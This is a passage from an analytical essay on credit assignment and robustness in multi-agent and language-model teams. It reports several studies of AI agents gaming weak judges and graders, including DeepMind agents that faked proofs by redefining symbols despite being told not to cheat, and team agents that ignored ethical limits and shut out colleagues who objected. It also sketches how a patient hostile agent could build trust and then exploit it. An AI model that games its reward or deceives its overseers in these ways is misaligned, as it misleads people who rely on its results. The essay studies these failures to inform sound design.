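Collusion is harder to prevent, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose A and C work together. C's reports earn 12, and an honest writer, D, could write reports that earn 14. C bids 20 for A's survey and loses 8 on the job, but the 20 goes to A. If A paid 5 for the right to do the survey, A and C together make a profit of 7. They can even out their gains by swapping roles on later jobs. To outbid C, D would have to pay A more than 20 and would earn only 14, so the client keeps getting the worse report.

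In the experiments, the system set the bids, so agents could not agree on one. But language-model agents might become parasites like Holland's in another way. They read the shared workspace to decide whether to wake up, so an agent could profit by writing something that wakes a high bidder unnecessarily. If this kept happening, the high bidder would lose money, but the agent that woke it could keep its earnings until the market adjusted. Nobody has yet shown this in Economy of Minds.

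### One party with several identities

The examples so far assume that the system can tell its members apart. That assumption fails when one party enters under several names, which is the problem of duplicate identities.

Take a task that pays 12 if either of two members does it. The Shapley value gives them 6 each, because whichever arrives first adds 12 and the other adds nothing. If one member enters twice, there are three identical participants, who get 4 each. The duplicating member now collects 8 and the honest one gets 4. With k copies, it collects

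12k/(k + 1),

which is 9 for three copies and 11 for eleven. The Shapley value treats identical participants equally and always pays out the full 12, so this formula follows whenever the copies count as separate members.

Copying doesn't always pay. If surveyor A enters the surveying team twice, A's combined Shapley value stays at 2, because a third surveyor makes surveyors less scarce relative to the writer. C would lose by entering as two interchangeable writers. But C could gain by dividing the report into two files, both of which the client needs, and delivering them under different names. C could also deliver three overlapping files, any two of which make up a complete report. This table gives C's total reward when A, B and C all work:

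| Credit rule | One identity | Two, either suffices | Two, both needed | Three, any two suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8.4 |
| Difference reward | 12 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Banzhaf index | 9 | 9 | 9 | 13.5 |

C does the same work in every column, but under every rule in the table, at least one way of presenting that work under false names earns more credit.

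### Rules that do not reward copies

A payoff rule is replication-robust if a member can never increase its total by adding exact copies of itself. The difference reward has this property because it gives interchangeable members 0, as it did surveyors A and B, even though both were honest. But it does not protect against splitting, because C can double its reward by splitting into two identities that are both indispensable.

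The Banzhaf index, which weights all coalitions equally, is also replication-robust. A copy contributes something only in coalitions that contain none of the other copies. Two copies each get half of what one would get alone, so their total stays the same, while three each get a quarter, so their total falls. But the amounts assigned to all members can add up to more than the reward, as they do in the surveying team. Scaling them down to match the reward would bring back the gain from copying in the simple two-member task, because every identity would again get an equal share of the 12.

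Another approach is to reduce payments for similar contributions. In the two-member task, the designer could divide each Shapley share by the number of participants who made the same contribution. Two honest members would get 3 each. If one of them entered twice, its total would fall to 2.67, so copying would not pay. But half of the 12 would go unpaid even when everyone was honest, and the duplicate would cut the other member's reward from 3 to 1.33. A competitor who wanted to drive that member out might accept the small loss. The rule also depends on recognizing copies, which a language model can easily reword.

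### Mechanisms that withstand false names

Mechanism designers use a broader requirement called false-name-proofness, which means that no participant can gain by using several identities, whatever each identity reports. This is stricter than strategy-proofness, which only covers what a participant reports under one identity.

Suppose a system sells two slots of processing time. Agent X would pay 10 for both slots together and nothing for one. Agent Y values the pair at 8. In the standard extension of the Vickrey auction to several items, the slots go to the combination of bids with the highest total, and each winner pays the loss it causes the other bidders. If Y bids honestly, X wins. If Y instead enters as two agents, each bidding 8 for a different slot, their bids total 16 and they win. If one of them were absent, the other bidders' best total would be X's 10. With it present, they get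 8, so each of the two pays 2. Y gets both slots for 4, although X valued them more.

The system could prevent this by selling the slots only as a pair, at the second-highest bid. Extra bids from Y could then never lower Y's price. But the system couldn't split the slots between agents, even when that would be worth more. If two other agents each valued a different single slot at 7, giving each the slot it wanted would be worth 14, but X would win the pair and the result would be worth only 10.

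Checking identities avoids these losses only if one party can't register twice. Miller and Drexler proposed unforgeable trademarks, which stop an agent from posing as somebody else. But their rules let anyone set up a new trademarked identity, so trademarks would not stop duplicates. An entry fee could stop them. In the two-member task, a fee of 2 per identity would remove the incentive to duplicate, because a second identity gains 2 and each further one gains less. But the same fee would take everything that A or B earns from the Shapley value in the surveying team.

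The Hayek machine has some protection against unearned credit. Payments between two agents with the same owner cancel out, and each new agent's starting capital comes from its creator. Economy of Minds gives new agents starting money without charging the parent. Its agents cannot register copies of themselves, but if they could, this money would be a reason to do so.

### When fair credit favors the worse route

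A member can also collect too much credit by choosing how to do the work. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) models this. One participant, the creator, chooses between different ways of producing the result, and a credit rule then divides its value. Everybody in the model knows what each person contributed and what the result is worth, so the extra credit doesn't come from false claims.

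Suppose a software engineer can add a feature by using an existing library or by writing all the code from scratch. With the library, the feature is worth 12 and depends on both the library and the engineer's work, so the Shapley value gives the engineer and the library's author 6 each. Written from scratch, the feature is harder to maintain and worth only 7, but the engineer gets all 7. The engineer therefore has a reason to avoid the library, even though users lose 5.

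Doron-Arad and Mossel proved that this conflict is not specific to the Shapley value. It affects every credit rule that meets these conditions:

- The shares add up to the value of the result.
- Anyone who would contribute nothing by any route gets nothing.
- Overlapping contributions don't earn extra credit when the rule considers them together. This is a weaker version of the additivity axiom.

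No such rule can always give an influential creator a reason to choose the most valuable route. A route that nobody took has produced no value to share, so under the first and third conditions, credit can depend only on the route taken. A creator who contributes nothing to the best route therefore gets nothing for choosing it. They do better by choosing a route that depends on their own work, even if its value is a tiny fraction of the best one's.

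Their solution is to drop the third condition and split the value equally among everyone who could have contributed by some route. The engineer then gets 6 for using the library and 3.5 for rewriting it, and so uses the library. But the library's author would get 3.5 for unused work if the engineer ignored the library.

This rule also brings back the problem of duplicate identities. If the library's author publishes a second copy under another name, there are three possible contributors instead of two. The engineer would still choose the library but get only 4 of the 12, and the author would get 8.

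## When the whole team learns to please its judge

A team can go wrong without any member exploiting another, as when the surveying team pads a report because the client pays by the page. Language-model teams run this risk whenever another language model scores their work but can't check it properly. The designer still has to choose how to assign credit for that score among the members, and the choice might affect how far the team drifts from its intended task.

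### Factored for the wrong score

Let J be the judge's score. A difference reward computed from J has the form J(z) − D(z₋ᵢ), so it is factored with respect to J. Tumer and Wolpert define factoredness relative to a particular objective, so this reward is factored with respect to the global objective G only if any change by a single member that raises J also raises G, and vice versa.

Suppose a reviewer who never visits the land gives a complete report 12 points and adds 3 for attractive maps. A has already done the survey and C is writing it up. B can either draw maps or recheck the boundaries, which the client would value but the reviewer wouldn't notice. Under the team reward, B gets 15 for drawing maps and 12 for rechecking. Under the difference reward, B gets 3 and 0, so B gains 3 points by choosing the maps under either rule.

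Both rules are factored for the judge's score, so they always rank moves the same way. The difference reward only makes the higher-scoring move easier to learn. In theory, then, a team trained with it should learn to please a bad judge sooner.

### Park's experiment

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Park, found the opposite. Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each with its own small set of trainable weights, solved coding problems together in a group chat of up to eight turns. They were told the chat was private, but a weaker model, Llama-3.2-3B, read the chat and the final code and gave a score from 0 to 1. Park separately ran tests to check whether the code worked, but the judge never saw these tests and the results were not used in training.

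Park compared three credit rules:

- *Team reward:* every agent gets the judge's score.
- *Counterfactual credit:* each agent gets the judge's score minus the score after resampling that agent's contribution, with its teammates' messages unchanged. Park calls this COMA, although it has no learned critic.
- *Individual grades:* the judge grades each agent separately.

Each team trained for 240 steps on 200 problems, with five runs per rule. Park then tested the teams on 50 new problems. The ranges are standard errors across the five runs.

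| Agents and credit rule | Judge's score | Programs that worked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Three, team reward | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Three, counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Three, individual grades | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

The gap under counterfactual credit is about four standard errors smaller than under individual grades and about two and a half standard errors smaller than under the team reward. The difference from the single agent's gap is less clear. Roughly half of the advantage over the team reward comes from more working programs and half from a lower score. Park had expected individual grades to widen the gap, but they did no worse than the team reward.

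The judge was easy to fool. Across the 1,000 test programs, it gave working ones an average score of 0.73 and failing ones 0.61. About half the programs failed, and roughly four in five of those still scored at least 0.5. In one case, the code failed every test, but the judge praised the team for improving it "through discussion and peer review."

The small gap between the judge and the tests under counterfactual credit shows only that the judge overrated this team's programs less on average. It doesn't support Park's conclusion that the two nearly agreed. A judge that gave every program 0.63, whether or not it worked, would also have an average gap of 0.03 for a team whose programs worked 60 percent of the time.

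Park also says that the effect grew with training, but on the new problems the gaps under individual grades and counterfactual credit differed by 0.21 at step 120 and 0.22 at step 240. Park gives no results on these problems for untrained teams, so counterfactual credit may have improved the agents' programming or only preserved skill that the other rules reduced. The experiment also used only one pair of models and one kind of task, so the size of the effect may differ for other teams.

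### Why counterfactual credit might have helped

The counterfactual team may have learned less well how to please the judge. The training method had each team attempt a problem four times and computed an advantage for each attempt, positive if the attempt scored above the average of the four and negative if it scored below. As Park describes the method, it then multiplied this advantage by each agent's credit.

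Suppose an attempt scores 0.5 when the average is 0.7, and resampling one agent's contribution would have raised the score to 0.6. That agent's credit is −0.1 and the advantage is also negative, so their product is positive. Training then makes the contribution more likely, even though it lowered the score, so the rule is not factored even for the judge's score. The team reward doesn't have this problem, because the judge's score is never negative.

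A weaker push toward the judge would fit the counterfactual team's lower score. The team still learned substantially, since its share of working programs on the training problems rose by 0.13, compared with 0.15 under the team reward. One could test this explanation by using the counterfactual difference directly as the advantage, without multiplying, or by comparing teams at points in training where the judge scores them equally. If their gaps were also equal at those points, the credit rule would only have slowed the drift.

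Redundancy could also explain the result. The judge rewarded signs of teamwork, which all three agents could supply. If one agent's messages changed but the discussion still looked thorough, the score would stay almost the same, so that agent would get almost no credit for looking thorough. Surveyors A and B got 0 for the same reason when both did the survey. Working code may be less redundant, because it can depend on one agent's correction. An experimenter could check this by changing only the chat, then only the code, and measuring how much the credit changes each time.

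Park's way of resampling may also affect the gap. It keeps the teammates' messages the same, so the judge can end up reading replies to a message that is no longer there. In the replay method of Chen and colleagues, later agents respond to the new message. Park's method misses any effect an agent has through its teammates. This could make the gap larger or smaller, and rerunning the later turns would show which.

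Individual grades might work better if a checked result limited their influence. Li and colleagues tested SEPO, a method in which agents evaluate themselves and each other but the reward depends mostly on the external task outcome. It often helped on mathematics problems, though the gains varied between models and datasets. Park's teams had no checked outcome in their reward.

### Adding up scores for each step

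The closest independent evidence that a credit rule can affect this kind of gaming comes from single-model training. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems, with a second model scoring each step of the solution. The usual rule credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Their rule uses the lowest of those scores instead, and gives no credit to steps after the worst one.

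Suppose three planning steps score +1 each and the faulty solution that follows scores −1. Under the sum, the first planning step gets 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so training encourages it, while the solution gets −1. Models trained with the sum learned to plan without solving the problem. Under the minimum, all four steps get −1.

Training with the sum collapsed almost at once. Models trained with the minimum performed about as well as those trained on checked answers and took 30 percent as many training steps. This result is easier to explain than Park's, because the minimum changes what the model is trained to maximize. Some incentive to game the reward remains, since a response that planned and then stopped would still have a minimum of +1. Cheng and colleagues also saw models write only one step, or none, and found that adding a small share of checked answers reduced the gaming further.

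### Paying an orchestrator to delegate

A proxy can also be a simple count. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes training an orchestrator, a model that splits a task among sub-agents working in parallel. Only the orchestrator learns, because the sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions. Their replies count as part of the orchestrator's environment.

The report gives credit assignment as one reason for this design. Whether the final answer is right or wrong, some sub-agents may have done well and others badly. With frozen sub-agents, nobody has to decide which of them to strengthen. The designer still can't tell whether a particular sub-agent was needed. Zhang points out that this requires comparing the run with one in which the orchestrator never created that sub-agent.

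The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

The last term measures the quality of the final result. The first is a bonus for creating sub-agents, because orchestrators otherwise tended to settle into doing everything alone. But this bonus can lead to what the report calls spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The middle term therefore rewards subtasks that the sub-agents finish. This can't fully prevent the problem, since pointless subtasks are often easy to finish.

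Moonshot's stronger safeguard is to reduce both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so that only the final result counts by the end. Zhang notes that the company hasn't published the schedule. If the weights fall too early, the orchestrator may go back to working alone, and if they fall too late, it may have learned to create useless sub-agents.

The training also limits "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 4, 6 and 20, the total is 21. Splitting the 20-step job evenly between two sub-agents reduces the total to 11. Adding ten sub-agents that each do one trivial step doesn't change the total, so the limit neither encourages nor discourages empty work.

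On broad search tasks, the system scored 79.0 percent on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, compared with 72.8 percent for a single agent, and ran up to 4.5 times faster. These results don't isolate the effect of the credit design, because the system wasn't compared with a team whose sub-agents also learned. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page for the version that runs on the newer Kimi K3, still describes frozen sub-agents and fading bonuses.

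### Teams that drift without training

A team can also move toward a proxy without being trained to. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethical guidelines. Ten of the tasks were based on real cases in which US agencies had acted against companies. In these, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that another lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. The other two were to write software that recommended news articles and software that chose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

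With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22 percent of the ethics gap in the consulting tasks. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

The transcripts suggest two causes. First, when a manager divided the work, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections ignored ethical limits that weren't in their instructions. Second, when other agents objected, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. Reviewers didn't reliably help. In one news task, an agent that had written a balanced ranking program approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation.

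No credit rule was involved, because nobody rewarded or retrained the agents. Better credit would not have restored a limit that the manager left out of the instructions. A better model sometimes helped, as the difference between the ethics scores of teams and single agents shows:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |
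| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 improved the scores of teams and single agents equally, so the gap remained. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and there was a gap in only some tasks. This evidence shows that teams can behave worse than their members, but it doesn't show that they generally do.

### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

A 2026 Google DeepMind study shows how competition for credit can speed up the drift. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, the researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements and told them not to cheat. An automatic grader checked the proofs, and a shared library published those the grader accepted.

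After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found that it could redefine a problem's symbols so that the statement became trivially true. Others learned the trick from the library and from messages. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. By the grader's count, their success rate was now 100 percent, but the true rate was about 52 percent.

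Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated, nine readily and five after hesitating. Another 24 objected, and 62 never noticed the exploit. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that each problem closed permanently once an agent's solution was accepted, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and get nothing because a cheat had finished first. Some of the agents that switched to cheating gave this as a reason. Others had seen false proofs pass and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff.

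Dividing the credit differently would not have fixed the grader. Under a difference reward based on its verdicts, an agent that faked a proof nobody else had found would still have got full credit. Keeping problems open would at least have let honest agents earn credit for real proofs. The agents that objected could not challenge a false proof or remove it from the library, and nobody read the feedback channel where some of them reported the exploit.

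## How one faulty or hostile member can decide for the group

A credit rule can influence a member only if the member responds to its reward. A broken sensor doesn't, and neither does an agent that an outsider controls. A team that might contain such a member needs a way of combining reports that limits how much any single member can affect the group's decision.

Suppose five members estimate the same quantity and report 10, 10, 11, 9 and 1000. The mean is 208, while the median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, is 10. If the fifth member can guess the other four reports, it can set the mean to any number T by reporting 5T − 40. The median stays at 10 whatever the fifth member reports.

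### Ignoring the extremes

A trimmed mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end leaves 10, 10 and 11, with a mean of 10.3. But if two members report 1000 and the others report 9, 10 and 11, one false report remains after trimming and the result is 340. The median is then 11, still within the honest range. With three false reports, the median is 1000 too. No rule based only on the reported numbers can do better, because it can't distinguish three liars who agree from three honest members outvoting two liars.

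This protection has drawbacks even when everybody is honest. In a large group whose errors follow a normal distribution, the median needs about 57 percent more estimates than the mean to be equally precise. The median loses much more accuracy when the outlier is right. Suppose four members copy yesterday's reading of 10 for a river's pollution, and the fifth takes a new sample after a spill. The median is still 10, so the team ignores the only new measurement.

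Leonard and Levin (2022), in *Collective intelligence as a public good*, describe this as a trade-off between stability and flexibility. A group should ignore unimportant disturbances but respond to important signals, even weak or rare ones. They note that in models where people average their neighbors' opinions, a more extreme opinion has more influence. Limiting that influence keeps an extreme opinion from dominating without discarding it. If no report can count as more than 5 away from the median, for instance, the 1000 becomes 15 and the mean is 11. The outlier still has some effect, but the team can't tell from the result how bad the spill was, so taking another sample would be better than any formula.

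Experiments with people show that outliers can be worth following. In *Best-of-n decision making by human groups*, participants reached a decision by moving around, and groups with an informed minority succeeded more often and agreed faster. The informed participants also moved more independently of the group, so a rule that gave less weight to anyone who resisted the others would have reduced the influence of the people who knew the answer.

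### Why three members can't tolerate one traitor

The median also requires every member to see the same reports. Suppose four honest members report 9, 9, 11 and 11, and each calculates the median for itself. A Byzantine member can send 0 to some of them and 1000 to the others. Those who receive 0 get a median of 9 and those who receive 1000 get 11, although all four followed the same rule correctly.

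Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, asked when honest members can avoid this. In their version, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

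With three members and unsigned messages, one traitor is enough to make this impossible. Consider two situations:

- *Lieutenant 2 is the traitor.* The commander tells both lieutenants to attack, but lieutenant 2 tells lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. By the second condition, lieutenant 1 must attack.
- *The commander is the traitor.* The commander tells lieutenant 1 to attack and lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 honestly reports the order to retreat.

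Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both situations, so it must attack in both. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells it to. So in the second situation, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, which violates the first condition. More rounds of messages don't help if the traitor keeps its story consistent.

In general, tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 members. Suppose six members could tolerate two traitors. Three members could then each simulate two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two simulated members, so the three could tolerate one traitor. But three members can't tolerate one traitor, so six can't tolerate two. Settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, doesn't lower the requirement.

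Four members can reach agreement even if one is a traitor. The commander sends its order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what it received to the other two, and each follows the majority of its three values. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two correct values out of three. If the commander sends three different orders, all the lieutenants have the same three values and follow a fixed default such as "retreat". This takes 9 messages. Lamport and colleagues' method for larger groups takes 156 messages for seven members with two traitors, and 3,609 for ten members with three.

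With signed messages, loyal members can agree however many traitors there are, provided nobody can forge a loyal member's signature and everyone can check it. In the first situation above, lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order to retreat, because it can't forge the commander's signature. In the second, the lieutenants show each other two conflicting signed orders, which proves that the commander is a traitor, and both follow the default.

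### Agreement on the wrong answer

Signatures prove who sent a message but not whether it is true. If surveyor A signs a false boundary and sends it to everybody, the team can agree on it without anyone breaking the protocol.

Lamport and colleagues wanted the loyal generals to agree on a plan and, as a separate goal, wanted to prevent a few traitors from making them adopt a bad one. They didn't define a bad plan, but suggested that the generals exchange opinions reliably and take a majority vote. A few traitors could then change the result only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case Lamport and colleagues argued that neither decision could be called bad.

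A close vote can still matter, because two options may have very different consequences even when the loyal generals are unsure which is better. Suppose seven generals include two traitors, and the five loyal ones favor attacking by three to two. The traitors vote to retreat, so retreat wins four to three and all five loyal generals retreat together, as the protocol requires. If attacking was the right choice, the traitors have caused the wrong decision.

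### Stubborn minorities and indifferent majorities

In a formal vote, every member counts equally. Many groups decide without one, and their members influence one another until most of them make the same choice. A stubborn member then has an advantage because it influences the others without changing much itself.

In *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups*, Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues (2011) simulated animals choosing between two targets. Each animal avoided collisions, stayed near its neighbors and matched their direction. It also had a preferred target and a weight that set how strong the preference was. Six animals preferred one target with a weight of 0.3, and five preferred the other. When the weights were equal, the six usually won. As the weight of the five increased, the five began to win.

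The researchers then added animals with no preference. When the minority's weight was 0.4, these uninformed animals tended to return control to the majority. They followed whichever direction was more common around them, which amplified the majority's small advantage in numbers. The effect grew as more uninformed animals joined, then slowly faded as random movement outweighed the influence of both factions. In a simpler version of the model, a minority with a strong enough preference won however many uninformed members there were.

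Couzin and colleagues tested the prediction on golden shiners, a schooling freshwater fish. They trained six fish to go to a blue target and five to go to a yellow one. Shiners naturally prefer yellow, so the minority had the stronger preference. They ran 18 trials each with 0, 5 and 10 untrained fish. Without untrained fish, the yellow minority usually won, and the majority won more often as untrained fish joined (P = 0.018). According to press reports quoted in Now I Know's *What Fish Can Teach Us About Voting*, the schools chose yellow about 80 percent of the time with no untrained fish, and blue more than 60 percent of the time with ten. In 18 trials, that would be about 4 blue choices with no untrained fish and about 11 with ten.

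When the six fish in the majority were trained to yellow, they won 12, 16 and 11 of the 18 trials with 0, 5 and 10 untrained fish respectively, so the untrained fish made no clear difference. The untrained fish presumably shared the natural preference for yellow, which makes their effect in the main experiment more striking. However, the experiment was small and tested only one species.

The prediction also depends on how animals respond to their neighbors. *Heterogeneous Preference and Local Nonlinearity in Consensus Decision Making* (2016) describes a model in which uninformed members strengthen the majority if they respond roughly in proportion to the opinions around them. If their response is highly nonlinear, they help the strongly biased minority instead.

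*Consensus decision making on a complete graph* (Sarkanych, Sevinchan and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for this model that shows how much a nonlinear response can change a member's choice. If six of an uninformed member's ten neighbors favor option X, the member chooses X with a probability of 60 percent under a proportional response and 98 percent under a steep one. A biased member who gives each neighbor for X only a third of the weight chooses X 33 percent of the time under the proportional response, but only 0.1 percent of the time under the steep one. The steep response therefore makes biased members almost impossible to sway, which may be part of why it favors them.

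Sarkanych and colleagues also found that a large uninformed population doesn't guarantee majority control. In one of their cases, a group of 100 would have 70 uninformed members, 18 with a weak preference for one option and 12 with a preference for the other. If the 18 count each neighbor on their side as 1.5 neighbors, the 12 win once they count each neighbor on theirs as more than about 1.85. The calculation assumes that every member influences every other, which isn't the case in a school of fish.

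*Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues, 2026) models a different role for uninformed members. They slow the group's changes of direction without favoring either side, which helps the group hold a compromise. With them, the group takes longer to split as the conflict grows, but compromise still becomes impossible at the same level of conflict. In a team, this delay might give a supervisor more time to step in.

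All these cases have two opposing factions. If the only members with a preference all share it, indifferent members have no opposing majority to amplify. Calvo Martín, Eeckhout and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus driven by a minority in heterogenous groups of the cockroach*, mixed cockroaches that preferred a scented shelter with others that had learned to have no preference. The more cockroaches preferred the scent, the more often the group chose it, but consensus was equally robust however many had the preference. A hostile agent among indifferent teammates would be in the same position as a minority that preferred the scent. Adding neutral agents protects a team only if enough other members already prefer the right option.

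One person can also sway a small human group. In *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making*, one person imposed their private answer on a group of three in 34.5 percent of trials, compared with 46.2 percent for a majority. The simulations in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* suggest that this happens partly because hesitant people become more confident after meeting someone very confident, then help spread that person's opinion, even if it is wrong.

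### Working out which teammate is hostile

Learning agents that work together repeatedly have more evidence about each other than a single set of reports. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) models each agent as having a hidden type, either cooperative or hostile. Types are assigned at random at the start of an episode and stay fixed until it ends. A hostile agent's actions come from an attacker's policy, which may be the worst possible one for the team. The other agents don't know who is hostile, but they update their beliefs from what they observe.

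Suppose surveyor A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B is hostile. A hostile B would give a bad measurement 90 percent of the time, and an honest B 10 percent of the time. After one bad measurement, the chance that B is hostile is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 percent.

The probability that B is hostile starts at 10 percent, rises to 50 percent after one bad measurement, and reaches 90 percent after a second. Suppose that working with an honest B earns A 10, working with a hostile B loses A 20, and working alone earns A 4. At the start, cooperation is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, so A should cooperate. After one bad measurement, it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so A should work alone.

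Li, Guo and colleagues argue that earlier methods either optimized the average result over all possible types or assumed that every teammate was hostile, which made agents too cautious. Their method instead trains agents to act on their current beliefs about their teammates' types. In theory, it does at least as well as the averaging approach against a worst-case attacker in the long run, because the beliefs converge on the true types. The best policies may have to include some randomness, since an attacker could exploit a predictable defense.

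They tested the method on a simple matrix game, a foraging task and StarCraft II. It outperformed earlier methods by large margins, both against attackers trained to do as much damage as possible and against teammates that acted at random. The attacker controlled only one agent per episode, although the framework could be extended to several.

The long-run guarantee holds only if a hostile agent behaves differently from an honest one. If a hostile B gave bad measurements only as often as an honest B, A's estimate would stay at 10 percent forever. B would do no extra damage in the meantime, but an agent can change its behavior in this model even though its type is fixed, so B could later make one disastrous move and A would have no warning.

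### Scoring the credibility of language models

Language-model teams can keep a record of past performance without retraining anyone. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a credibility score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. After each question, a judge model rates the team's answer from −1 to 1 and divides responsibility for it among the agents in shares that add up to 1. The published update rule is

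new score = old score × (1 + η × share × rating),

where η sets the speed of learning. A coordinator model then sees the scores when it combines the agents' answers to the next question. In the simplest version, without communication, the shares are Shapley values instead of the judge's estimates.

The published rule would lower every contributor's score after a wrong answer. The paper's worked examples fit a different rule, which subtracts 0.2, the equal share in a team of five, from each agent's share and sets η to about 0.1. Under this rule, an agent with less than an equal share of a failure gains credibility. In one example, the team answered C when the correct answer was B. Two agents that had settled on A, which was also wrong, gained credibility because the judge assigned them no responsibility. Another agent had answered C throughout, but its score didn't change because the judge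 gave it exactly an equal share.

The main tests used teams of two honest agents and three with instructions to give plausible wrong answers. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

| Agents and task | Connections | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | Random | 65 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5, multiple-choice mathematics | Random | 17.5 | 43 |
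| Llama 3.2, school mathematics (GSM8K) | Chain | 23 | 43 |
| Mistral, research questions | Chain | 84 | 77 |

The scores helped in most of the combinations tested. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy with the scores stayed near 31 percent as the number of hostile agents in a team of five rose from one to four, while the other methods never exceeded 24 percent.

Two honest agents could prevail over three hostile ones because of the judge, which in the mathematics tests compared the team's answer with a reference solution. A team working on a new problem wouldn't have such a solution, and no rule based only on the agents' answers could reliably identify the honest side. In an earlier version of the paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues also state that they trust the coordinator. An attacker who controlled the coordinator or the judge wouldn't need a majority of the agents.

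When the researchers replaced the judge, GPT-4o mini, with the much weaker Llama 3.2, the best result on GSM8K fell by 54 percent. Even the stronger judge often accepted faulty code. On 50 programming problems, a single agent solved 32 percent before any discussion, but the team with credibility scores solved 12 to 16 percent.

Simple majority voting beat credibility scoring on GSM8K, even with three hostile agents out of five. The hostile agents sometimes switched to the correct answer during the discussion, perhaps because the honest ones persuaded them. This suggests they were weak attackers, so the gains in the table may not carry over to hostile agents that never switch.

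### Earning trust and spending it

A patient attacker could answer honestly until it had a high score, then use its influence on the one decision it cares about. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't test this. They instructed their hostile agents to mislead from the first question, and they acknowledge that more sophisticated agents might escape detection.

The rule from the worked examples shows how this could happen. Suppose one of five agents does honest, useful work and gets a share of 0.4 in each of 30 correct answers, while the others get 0.15 each. Its score rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, and the others fall to about 0.43. If the team then weights votes by these scores, the agent needs only one ally, or one teammate that makes the same mistake, to beat the other three by 1.34 to 1.29. With equal votes, the two would lose. If the judge gives the agent a share of 0.4 in the resulting failure,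 its score drops only to 0.89. It would take about 30 such failures to bring it back to 0.5.

Scores could fall faster than they rise, but then a judge that blames the wrong agent would quickly ruin an honest agent's score. Capping each agent's weight at 0.6 would also help, because the trusted agent and its ally would then lose the vote 1.03 to 1.29. But the cap would make it harder for two reliable agents to outweigh three hostile ones, which was the purpose of the scores. Neither change helps if an agent with a ruined score can rejoin under a new name and start again at 0.5.

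The attacker has to do useful work to gain influence. If all decisions matter about equally, a team may still benefit overall from a member that gives one bad answer after 30 good ones. The risk is greatest when the stakes are uneven. Surveyor A could measure thirty garden plots accurately, then report a false boundary for the one piece of land worth stealing. A's record on the gardens shows that A can measure, but it is weak evidence of what A will do when a lie is worth much more.

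## Steering other members through what they learn

Besides adapting to the team's scoring rule, a manipulative member can shape what its teammates learn. Learning agents repeat whatever brings them more reward, and one member's reward usually depends on what the others do. A member that can predict how a teammate responds to reward can therefore influence that teammate's rewards so that it learns behavior that suits the manipulator. The teammate's credit may be accurate throughout, because the behavior it learns does increase its reward.

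### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In this game, players X and Y each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, defecting always earns more, but over many rounds each player can react to the other's past moves.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that X can force a linear relation between the two average scores, whatever Y does. In the extortionate version, the relation is

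X's score − 1 = χ × (Y's score − 1),

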